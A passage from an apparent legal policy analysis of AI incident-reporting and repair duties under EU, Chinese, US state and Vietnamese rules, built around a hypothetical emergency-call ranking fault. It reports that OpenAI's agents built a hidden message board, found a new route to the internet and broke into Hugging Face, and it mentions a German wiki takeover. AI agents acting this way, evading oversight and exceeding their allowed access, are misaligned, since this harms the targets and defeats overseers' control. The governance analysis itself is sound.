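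The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and these can include a recall, a withdrawal or a ban on making the product available, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Seven days is too long to protect the next caller. A provider may also have up to 15 days to report an injury, so an authority could meet its deadline and still act 22 days after the provider learned of the harm. Under Article 20, the provider must act without waiting for the authority.

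The deployer can usually act fastest, because it can stop using the product. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when people follow the instructions. The deployer must do this even if nobody has been hurt and the cause is unproven. The paragraph makes no exception for services that are dangerous to interrupt, so an emergency call centre needs a manual procedure it can start at any hour.

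If the deployer cannot reach the provider after a serious incident, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary adjustments. The Commission's draft would treat 24 hours without an answer as a failure to reach the provider. The call centre could then be responsible for investigating and correcting a product whose model it cannot inspect. It could do little more than preserve its records and keep the product switched off.

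None of this helps callers yet, because Articles 20 and 26 are among the rules postponed to December 2027 for emergency-call systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same date for the duty to report serious incidents. This supports the reading that Article 73 does not yet bind anyone in practice either.

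### Models with systemic risk

For models with systemic risk, the reporting duty in Article 55 requires the developer to describe "possible corrective measures" but does not expressly require it to carry them out. However, the same article gives the developer a general duty to mitigate systemic risks, and a serious incident may show that its existing safeguards are inadequate.

The Code of Practice makes it harder for a developer to report a problem without fixing it. Companies that sign the Code must include their corrective actions and a root cause analysis in their reports. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A separate commitment requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a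 model as necessary if its systemic risks become unacceptable.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a recall itself (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Publicly, it has so far only asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after their recent incidents.

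### Correction and interruption in China

Article 14 of China's binding Interim Measures on generative AI requires a service provider to stop illegal content and correct the model, for example through further training. A filter can block a known output within hours, but the model may still produce variations of it, which the correction is meant to address. A consultation draft of April 2023 gave companies three months to retrain, but the final text sets no such deadline.

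Under the same article, if a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must respond with measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating the user's service. Neither rule covers the emergency-call case, in which the model produces no illegal content and no user breaks the law.

Article 43 of the Scholars' Draft (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*) would require all developers and service providers to take immediate measures to handle a security incident. Article 56 would add duties for "critical AI", which includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. A product that decides which emergency caller gets help first probably belongs in this category.

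The draft requires developers and service providers of critical AI to have an emergency plan ready. When an incident occurs, they must immediately activate the plan, gather information about the risk, take appropriate remedial measures and promptly report to the authority. They may interrupt operation when necessary, but must resume it promptly once they have removed the risk. The draft also requires regulators to organise regular emergency drills.

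Article 56 permits interruption but does not require it. The Model Law is stricter, since its Article 34 requires the developer to suspend or take down a product until a fault it caused is resolved. A plausible justification for Article 56's softer wording is that some critical systems are more dangerous when they are off than when they work badly. But it leaves the decision to a company that loses money during downtime.

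Article 56 of the Scholars' Draft allows use of a suspended system to resume once the risk has been removed, although it does not require anyone outside the company to confirm the removal. Articles 20 and 26 of the AI Act do not specify when a deployer may start using a suspended system again.

### The American state laws order no repair

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident on time, but not to fix anything afterward. Its incident section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows the Office of Emergency Services to review reports and pass them to other parts of government, but not to order a suspension or a correction.

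The reporting section of New York's RAISE Act also doesn't require developers to repair the harm. Any such duty under the Act comes from the risk plans of large frontier developers, and depends on what the plan promises. A developer that promises to suspend a model after losing control of it has to do so, but a promise only to "assess the situation" commits it to very little. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need such a plan. Other laws, such as those on negligence, may still give a company strong reasons to act.

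### Repair and evidence

A repair changes the system that investigators need to examine. To find out whether the update harmed the caller, they would want to run the same call through the old and new versions of the model and compare the rankings. If the developer has overwritten the new version, investigators cannot make this comparison, and the Commission's "but-for" test becomes much harder to apply.

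Investigators also need the recording of the call, the ranking, the product's settings, the logs, and a record of what the call handlers saw and did. A model can behave differently with other settings or instructions, so having the weights alone may not be enough to reproduce the error.

Evidence is easier to preserve with AI than with cars or aircraft. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so a developer can preserve the faulty model exactly and still take it out of service. Repair conflicts with preserving evidence mainly when people act in a hurry or when nobody realises what a repair will erase.

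According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy activity by AI agents knocked out an internal service for software packages on 4 July 2026. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped a message board that the agents had improvised inside the service. An internal team had seen signs of the board in May, but the people leading the response did not know about it or how much the agents were communicating.

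OpenAI then resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet, and within days they broke into Hugging Face. The company has not reported that the rebuild destroyed evidence, and its published timeline goes back to the first message in May, so other records evidently survived. The larger mistake was restarting before it understood what had gone wrong. Under the test in the Scholars' Draft, the restart would have been premature because the risk remained.

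After tracing the break-in to its own models, OpenAI took stronger measures. It quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible, which kept the model out of use without destroying it, and paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). According to OpenAI, Hugging Face used its own open-source models to begin reconstructing the intrusion.

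### What Article 73(6) forbids

Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". The European Commission's current text restricts investigations but does not mention emergency repairs, and it does not require the provider to get the authorities' permission.

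Under the Commission's draft guidance, the rule is broader and covers any change that could hinder the authority's assessment, such as software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs. Under this reading, returning to the earlier model could require prior notice even if the only purpose is to protect callers. The final guidance may be narrower, but a careful company would follow the broad reading because giving notice takes little effort. Article 73(5) allows the first report to be incomplete, so a few lines could be enough.

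A more serious weakness is that the rule binds the AI Act provider of the high-risk system, but does not bind a developer merely for having made the model inside it. In the emergency-call case, the first service provider must follow the rule, but only the developer can preserve the faulty weights. If the developer overwrites them on its own initiative, it does not breach Article 73(6). The service provider would need a contract that requires the developer to keep old versions.

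Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. An investigation could last longer than that, so after an incident the call centre should suspend any automatic deletion.

### A sequence for the emergency-call case

Leaving the fault in place endangers the next caller who speaks the dialect, while a hasty overwrite could destroy the proof of what happened to the last one. The following order avoids both:

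1. **Stop relying on the ranking.** The call centre switches to its manual procedure. This protects callers from the fault without changing the product or the model.
2. **Save the evidence.** The call centre and the first service provider secure the recording, the ranking, the logs and the product's settings. The developer locks away an exact copy of the updated model, along with the data it used for the update.
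3. **Inform the authority.** The service provider sends a short first report, which states that it intends to return to the earlier model.
4. **Switch versions.** The developer makes the earlier model available again, and the service provider tests it on calls in several dialects, including the affected one, before the call centre relies on it.
5. **Investigate and correct.** The developer works on copies. It runs the injured caller's call through both versions, looks for the cause in the update, and retrains the model. It then checks that the correction has not made other callers worse off.

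With preparation, the first four steps could take less than a day. The service provider does not need to wait for a reply between the third and fourth steps unless the authority orders it to.

Notifying the authority before switching versions is harder if the call centre cannot cope without the product, for example during a major disaster. The companies might then have to switch within minutes, before anyone has written to the authority. This is defensible if the developer keeps an exact copy of the faulty model and the companies preserve the settings and logs, because the switch would then not affect the later evaluation of the causes. The service provider should still notify the authority as soon as it can.

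Retraining the live model without keeping a copy would be much harder to defend. It might protect callers just as well, but the injured caller could lose the best evidence that the update caused the delay. Article 73(6) doesn't say how long the faulty version must be kept, so the developer should keep it at least until the authority closes the case.

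## How duties are divided between developers and service providers

Each step in that sequence depends on companies sharing what they know. The call centre knows that help came late, and the first service provider knows how its product ranked the call. Only the developer knows what changed in the update and which other companies received it. If the first service provider keeps the complaint to itself, the developer will keep supplying a faulty model. If the developer repairs the model for that customer and tells nobody else, the second service provider may keep using the faulty version.

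Laws and drafts differ on who must notify whom after a safety incident. The 2023 Model Law requires the developer and the service provider to notify each other. The Scholars' Draft gives them a joint duty without dividing it. EU law creates a chain of notices that ends with the company whose name is on the product, while the American state laws bind only the model's developer. Vietnam's general AI law names four parties.

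### Two-way notice in the Model Law

Article 34 of the Model Law begins with a duty that both companies share. In DigiChina's translation, each must monitor for risks and immediately take remedial measures when it discovers a security defect or vulnerability. Once a security incident occurs, their tasks diverge:

1. The developer immediately takes remedial measures and notifies service providers.
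2. The service provider immediately deals with the incident on its side, reports it to the government and informs users, unless its measures prevent harm to them.
3. The service provider also notifies the developer, both of incidents and of defects that have not yet caused one.
4. The developer immediately evaluates the problem.
5. If the problem or risk already existed in research and development, the developer immediately notifies the other service providers. It suspends or takes down the product until it has solved the problem.
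6. The other service providers immediately act to control the risk in their own products.

Developers must tell service providers about faults they find in their own tests, and service providers must tell developers about complaints they receive.

Only the service provider has to report to the government under this article. The developer usually understands the cause of an incident best, but it has to explain the cause only to other companies, unless it also counts as a service provider because it licenses the model for money. Arguably, nobody would have to report an incident in an internal test, like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, if the developer had not yet offered the model to anyone.

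Most information enters the process when the service provider notifies the developer, but this duty has the weakest wording. The provider must notify the developer "in a timely way", while the developer must evaluate the problem "immediately". Neither term specifies a number of hours.

It is also unclear when the developer must warn other service providers. Article 34 sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation, which could take weeks. The developer must notify "AI providers" as soon as an incident occurs, and the text does not limit this to the provider whose product caused harm. If the initial notice must go to all providers, the second service provider would be protected sooner. But limiting it to the provider whose product caused harm fits the article better, because there would be little reason to require a later notice to "other" providers if the developer had already told everyone.

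This rule does not cover faults that arise outside development. Suppose the instructions that the first service provider's product gives the model had caused the low rankings. The developer would find nothing wrong with its own work and would not have to warn anyone, even if the second service provider had written very similar instructions.

Other articles of the Model Law make the exchange more workable. Article 33 requires both companies to keep records that let them trace a problem after an accident. Article 38 requires developers to share their risk records with service providers, as long as trade secrets stay protected. Under Article 43, developers of foundation models (large models that other companies build on) must help those companies meet their obligations.

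*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025), the current version of the Model Law, still gives developers and service providers separate obligations, according to its abstract. The abstract describes the division only in general terms and does not cover notices between companies. It also mentions a new "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, particularly when the cause of harm is uncertain. This could make companies more willing to tell each other about a fault before they know who caused it.

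### The joint duty in the Scholars' Draft

Article 43 of the Scholars' Draft, as translated by Zhang and colleagues, requires "AI developers and providers" to handle security incidents immediately and report major ones promptly. The article does not divide these tasks between the developer and the provider or require them to notify each other. It also does not specify whether one report is enough for both, but regulators could specify this in the reporting rules that the draft requires them to write.

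If the developer and the service provider share a duty to report an incident, neither can avoid it by claiming that the other was responsible. But either may assume that the other has already reported, and the developer may not know that an incident has occurred.

The draft leaves much of the division to contracts. Article 90 requires the developer of a foundation model to sign an agreement with the companies that build on it, covering matters including usage restrictions, "risk handling" and legal liability. A duty to share news of incidents would fit under risk handling. However, the article also permits a standard contract, and a large developer will usually write it.

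The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, gives a reason to be wary of this. In a model liability bill, it asserts that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with "limited ability to test or safeguard the underlying models". This claim comes from the bill's own findings, and it is about who pays for harm, not who gives notice of it. Still, a developer that can dictate terms on liability can probably dictate terms on notice too.

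Article 55 of the Scholars' Draft requires developers and service providers of "critical AI" to tell users about any security risk they find. The draft defines users as any individuals or organisations that use AI products and services, which arguably includes a company that builds a product on someone else's model. If so, the developer of a foundation model large enough to count as critical would have to tell the second service provider about the dialect fault without waiting for an evaluation to establish where it arose.

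### The EU chain

Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider. It must then inform the importer or distributor (the companies that bring a system into the EU or pass it along the supply chain) and the market surveillance authority. In draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

The call centre would therefore tell the first service provider, which is the AI Act provider of the product, and then the authority. The authority may hear of the incident from the call centre before the first service provider has worked out whether its product caused it. If the police run the emergency line, they do not have to pass on sensitive operational data.

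If a risk obliges a deployer to suspend a system, the deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay", according to the European Commission. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. It could apply when a call handler notices the bad rankings in time, although the near miss is probably not a serious incident.

Because the deployer takes over if it cannot reach the provider, a silent company cannot block the report.

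When the first service provider corrects a product that breaks the Act's requirements, it must also inform the product's distributors and deployers down the chain, so other call centres would learn of the fault. But neither the call centre nor the first service provider has an express duty to tell the developer. The second service provider is outside this chain because it sells a different product to different customers.

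### The gap between the model and the product

The link to the developer is missing because the AI Act regulates models and systems separately. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that one company can market a general-purpose model and another a product containing it, in which case each has its own obligations. The reporting duties in Articles 73 and 55 therefore apply in parallel, and the reports go to different authorities.

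Recital 115 of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The developer's responsibilities can therefore include harm in a customer's product. But the developer often cannot report such harm unless the customer tells it, and the Act does not expressly require the customer to do so.

Contracts are supposed to fill part of the gap. Article 25(4) of the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The first service provider could use this agreement to obtain the developer's help with the investigation that Article 73 requires.

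The paragraph has expressly covered suppliers of AI models since the 2026 amendments. During the negotiations, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that officials in the European Parliament wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.

Article 25(4) is less useful for warning other companies. Its purpose is to help the provider of one high-risk system comply, so it does not clearly require the developer to warn that provider about a fault that a different customer discovered. The second service provider could argue that it needs such warnings because it cannot keep its own product accurate if the developer withholds a known defect in the model. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only if the second product is also high-risk. A company that uses the same model to answer questions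 about parcel deliveries could not rely on Article 25 and would have to negotiate for warnings.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. An obvious addition would be a clause requiring both sides to report faults and the developer to warn its other customers.

### How a company becomes the provider

The EU chain depends on knowing which company is the provider, and that can change. Article 25(1) turns a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. In the emergency-call case, the call centre could become the provider in any of these ways:

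- **Rebranding.** The call centre puts its own name on the first service provider's product. The two may still agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
- **Substantial modification.** The call centre retrains the product on its own recordings, in a way that the assessment before the product's release did not anticipate.
- **A new purpose.** The call centre licenses a general-purpose AI assistant that nobody has classified as high-risk, and sets it to rank emergency calls.

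The call centre would then have to report and investigate incidents itself. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would have to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, targeted technical access, and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

This duty to disclose failure modes is the closest the Act comes to requiring a warning from the original provider. The provider can easily avoid it by clearly specifying, for example in its terms of use, that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The duty also applies only to providers of AI systems, so a developer that licenses just a model, as in the emergency-call case, probably has to cooperate only under the written agreement.

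It can be hard to tell whether a company using a general-purpose assistant is a deployer or a provider. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) writes that a company clearly becomes the provider if it builds a tool on a licensed AI system to filter and rank job applicants. The answer is less clear if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. The paper belongs to a series that companies including Apple and Microsoft supported, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its content.

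Uncertainty about who counts as the provider is especially awkward after an incident. On the Commission's reading, a deployer has to inform the provider within a day, and it may learn only then that it counts as the provider itself.

Updating a model may also change who counts as the provider. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruiting system with a newer version, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change. In the emergency-call case, the developer itself changed the model. Article 25 covers any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so on a literal reading a developer whose update spoils the rankings could become the provider of the whole product. The developer would reply that it changed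 only its own model and that the first service provider chose to accept updates automatically. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on both substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

Different rules apply when a company modifies a general-purpose model without building a high-risk system. Small changes do not create a new model under the Act. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the original developer then remains responsible for compliance, even for changes it did not make, unless the other company markets the modified model under its own name. The developer could therefore be responsible for a version of its model it has never seen, so it has good reason to require notice of incidents in its contracts.

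### The American laws and Vietnam's

California, New York and Illinois avoid the question of how to divide duties by regulating only frontier developers. These developers have to rely on their own monitoring, their contracts, customers' goodwill and the news to learn of harm in a customer's product.

This makes sense if the main purpose is to inform the government about dangerous models. The findings in a bill published by the New York State Senate describe incident reports as a way for the authorities to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A frontier developer is much better placed to notice that its model has deceived it or that somebody has stolen the weights than that ambulances are arriving late for people who speak one dialect.

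Vietnam's law, by contrast, gives almost everyone a duty. The National Assembly adopted it in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It defines developers as those who directly control the technical method, training data or model parameters, according to a translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Providers put a system into use under their own name, as in the EU, and deployers use it professionally. Users interact with the system or use its outputs.

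Article 12 makes developers, providers, deployers and users responsible for promptly detecting and correcting incidents that could cause harm. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system, and notify the authority at the same time. Deployers and users must record the incident, promptly report it and help resolve it.

The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins calls this "a collective obligation across the AI value chain", but the duties differ. Article 12 assigns the technical work to the companies that can do it and requires the others mainly to provide information. It does not specify whom deployers and users must notify.

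A Vietnamese decree that took effect on 1 May 2026 sets out some of these duties. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems must notify both providers and authorities of serious risks and incidents. Providers and deployers must each submit reports and preserve the relevant logs. The firm's summary does not mention a separate report from the developer, although the law itself requires developers to notify the authority.

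Vietnam's definition of a serious incident includes events that only pose a risk of significant harm. This partly makes up for Article 12 having no rule about warning other service providers. If the second service provider's product began to make equally dangerous mistakes, the developer would have to act even if no one had been hurt yet. But someone would first have to notice those mistakes, and a warning would make them easier to notice.

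### Whether the second service provider gets a warning

The table applies each set of rules to the emergency-call case, assuming that the rules are in force and that the developer and both service providers are separate companies.

| Rules | Who must tell the developer? | Who must report to an authority? | Must anyone warn the second service provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law | The first service provider | The first service provider | Yes. The developer must, at the latest when it traces the fault to development |
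| Scholars' Draft | Nobody expressly | The developer and the first service provider | Arguably the developer, if its model counts as critical AI |
| EU AI Act | Nobody expressly | The call centre and the first service provider; also the developer, if its model has systemic risk | Only if a contract requires it |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nobody | Nobody, because the injury is almost certainly not a critical safety incident | No |
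| Vietnam | Nobody expressly; the call centre must notify the first service provider if the system is high-risk | The developer, the first service provider and the call centre | No |

Only the Model Law clearly protects the second service provider, and it is not in force. Elsewhere, whether that provider is warned depends on a contract, a broad reading of the law or the developer's initiative.

An authority that receives reports could pass the warning on instead. National authorities in the EU must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents under Article 73(11), and the Scholars' Draft would have regulators run a system for AI security warnings. The European Commission's draft guidance has only one unfinished line on the Commission's role, which mentions an "Alert System" for other market authorities. But an authority that learns about a faulty emergency-call product may not know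 which model it uses, let alone who else has licensed that model, while the developer has a customer list and can write to everyone on it the same day.

Even the Model Law's warning would not reach some companies that need it. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system may then perform worse because its vendor tested it with the old estimates. The first vendor has no fault to report and may not know that the alarm system exists. Only the hospital knows that the two are connected, so the hospital would have to pass on news of the update.

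### Who should bear the duty

The simplest rule would place the duty on whoever learns of the harm first. This is fast, and nobody has to establish fault before sending a message. But a company can avoid the duty by not looking for problems. Laws can counter this by also requiring monitoring, as Article 26 of the EU AI Act does for deployers and Article 34 of the Model Law does for both developers and service providers.

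An outsider may be the first to learn of an incident, as in the Hugging Face breach and the takeover of the German wiki. Article 33 of the Model Law encourages outside organisations and individuals to tell companies about vulnerabilities but does not require them to.

Another option is to place the duty on whoever can fix the problem. According to the publisher's summary of Schnurr's work, responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". That seems to be the developer, which can retrain the model. Other considerations also matter. The journal article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* builds on four principles for dividing duties between companies: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

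In the emergency-call case, these principles do not all assign responsibility to the same company. The developer controls the model and is best able to find the cause. The first service provider could more easily foresee that callers would speak different dialects and that a wrong ranking could lead to deaths. Both make money from the product. A rule that puts every duty on the developer also has a practical flaw, because a developer can't fix a fault that nobody has reported to it.

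Each company's duty should match what it knows. The service provider should tell the developer as soon as it suspects that the model contributed to harm, and the developer should warn its other customers. Article 34 comes closest to this, but its warning may come too late. A developer should have to send a provisional warning once a fault in the shared model is plausible, without waiting to confirm it. In the emergency-call case, the warning could identify the update, the dialect and the symptom in two sentences. The second service provider could then test its own product, perhaps in only a few hours.

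### Duplicate reports, delay and open models

Giving duties to several companies means that an authority receives several reports of the same event, which is a real burden, especially for a small agency. But the reports would differ, because the first service provider can describe the injury and the ranking, while the developer can describe the update and how many other products contain it. An authority could give each incident a reference number and let the companies add to one file. Vietnam requires everyone to report through a single national portal, which should make it easier to match reports, but the portal was not yet running in early June 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

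A more serious worry is that each company will wait for the other. The first service provider may blame the model, the developer may blame the product's settings, and both may fear that a notice will look like an admission of liability. The Scholars' Draft is the most exposed to this problem because its joint duty leaves open who must act first. Separate duties reduce the risk if they do not depend on fault. The EU's rule that a deployer takes over after 24 hours without a response also helps, and a similar rule between service providers and developers would be worthwhile. Lawmakers could also specify that a notice is not an admission of liability.

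Vietnam already takes a similar approach to compensation. According to Viet Nam News, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim first and may then ask the provider or developer for reimbursement. Companies could handle notices the same way, sending them first and arguing about the cause afterwards.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection, because the developer can warn the second service provider that an update has made the model worse at one dialect without revealing the details of its own training methods, the caller's identity or the first service provider's name.

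Dividing duties is hardest when a developer has published its model's weights, because it then has no complete list of users to warn. Article 95 of the Chinese Scholars' Draft excludes free and open-source AI from the law. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. Its Article 25(4) excuses suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, from making a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. A developer probably could not negotiate such an agreement with thousands of strangers who download its model, so the licence that comes with the download may have to serve instead.

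A developer that cannot contact its users should not be completely exempt from warning them, because it can still publish a warning where they are likely to see it. It could post the warning on the model's download page and use the licence to tell service providers to check that page. Platforms that host models could also help. CERRE (2025) argues that the AI Act "barely contemplates" these platforms, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. A platform that requires people to log in before downloading a model can send them the warning directly, but this would not reach people who obtained a copy elsewhere.

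Publishing a warning about a security flaw can be dangerous, because attackers will read it too and the developer cannot correct copies of the model already in circulation. The developer may therefore be right to prepare a corrected version before publishing the details. Attackers have much less to gain from learning that a model misjudges the urgency of calls in one dialect, so the developer could publish that warning on the day it learns of the fault.

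## Reporting to authorities: recipients, deadlines and overlapping laws

Legal deadlines for reporting to the authorities depend on both how much time a developer is allowed and which event starts the count. For example, a 15-day limit that starts when a company learns of an injury can expire before a 72-hour limit that starts only when the company has found the cause.

### What starts the reporting period

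Under the European Commission's current text of Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider that establishes a likely link on the third day but waits until the fourteenth to report has therefore broken the rule, even though it reported within 15 days. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than ten days after becoming aware of the incident.

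The phrase "aware of the serious incident" is ambiguous. A serious incident is by definition one that an AI system led to, so a provider could claim that it knew of an injury but not of a serious incident until it had traced the injury to its system. The words "in any event" count against this claim. If the 15 days started only when the link was clear, the duty to report immediately would always apply first and the 15-day limit would have no effect.

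The text is also unclear about whose awareness starts the reporting period, because it refers to "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer". The reference to the deployer may cover only a deployer that reports because it cannot reach the provider, or it may mean that the deployer's knowledge also starts the provider's period. The Commission's draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to alert the provider, so the deadlines under the two readings should usually differ by about a day.

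For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, but a developer that has not signed it has no fixed deadline. According to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, the period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, which can be much later than the harm. For example, a developer may read about a delayed ambulance weeks before it learns that the emergency service relied on its model.

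California's reporting period starts when a frontier developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, but the incident section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not define "discovers". Some incidents qualify only if the model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that it has not discovered such an incident until it has determined whether the model deceived it and whether the deception demonstrates that increased risk.

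New York's RAISE Act gives developers less room to gain time by putting off the conclusion that an incident has occurred. In the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

### What a slow investigation can gain

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and also sells a high-risk product built on it. The company loses control of the model, and a customer suffers a serious injury. The company hears of the injury on day 0, finds logs on day 6 showing that the model is the likely cause, and completes its investigation on day 20.

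| Rule | Start of the period | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Day 0, but the likely link on day 6 requires an immediate report | Day 6 |
| Code of Practice | Day 6, or day 20 if only confirmed involvement counts | Day 21 or day 35 |
| California, SB 53 | Day 6, or day 20 if "discovering" means confirming | Day 21 or day 35 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Day 6 | Day 9 |

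Under the Code and SB 53, the company could gain two weeks by arguing that the reporting deadline starts only when its investigation is finished, and more if the investigation took longer. It could use that time to prepare its legal defence, or to complete a product launch or a funding round before the authorities start asking questions. Article 73 limits the benefit, because its outer deadline falls on day 15 even if the company has not yet found a likely link.

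A company can also delay reporting by not looking for incidents. The Code therefore requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. Signatories must also make it easier for other companies, users and third parties to report incidents to them or to the authorities. In the emergency-call case, the first service provider would therefore have a way to report the incident to the developer, although the Code does not require it to do so.

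None of these texts settles whose knowledge within a large company starts the reporting period. At OpenAI, the people who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board that another team had noticed in May. If a junior engineer's observation is enough, a deadline can pass before anyone responsible for reporting has heard of the problem. But counting only senior managers' knowledge gives a company a reason to keep bad news from them.

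OpenAI publicly confirmed the takeover of the German wiki on 5 September 2026, but Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew about it weeks earlier, according to TNW. A Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had filed its report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, or whether it met the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, if that limit applied.

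### Recipients and deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days from awareness | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
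| Code of Practice, under Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk that has signed the Code | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
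| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | The state office responsible for the Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours, as in California |
| China's national cybersecurity incident measures | Network operator | Cyberspace Administration of China | 4 hours from discovery for "relatively major" incidents | None in this summary |
| Moran's draft federal bill (not law) | AI developer | US Commerce Department | 7 days | None known |

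From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also require a report within 72 hours. Under the AI Act, a "widespread infringement" is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

Under Article 73, an incident in three member states requires reports to three authorities. According to the Commission's summary of the article, reports go to the AI Office instead when that office supervises the system directly. This mainly applies to products whose maker also developed the general-purpose model they use.

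The 24-hour rule in the American state laws applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, but most categories of critical safety incident require someone to have been harmed already. A developer that has lost control of a model and expects it to injure someone may therefore have no duty under the rule until the first injury, when a report can only help protect other people.

China's four-hour limit is the shortest in the table. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, it has applied since November 2025 to companies that build or operate networks in China or provide services through networks there. It covers "relatively major" incidents, which include a leak of personal information about at least a million people and a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The limit would therefore apply to a large data theft from an AI company but not to a harmful answer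 from a model that nobody has hacked. China's rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content but set no deadline in hours. The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft also set no deadline in hours and instead use words such as "immediately" and "promptly".

A draft federal bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would give AI developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents, security breaches and models with dangerous capabilities, according to Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. The department would alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. The draft sets no penalties yet. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the proposal will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

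### The emergency-call case, with dates

The high-risk rules for products such as the emergency-call system start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The following timeline is therefore set in 2028 and assumes that the product reached the market after the rules took effect, that the model has systemic risk and that its developer has signed the Code.

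| Date in 2028 | Event | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The caller waits too long and suffers serious harm | None yet, because nobody has connected the harm with the product |
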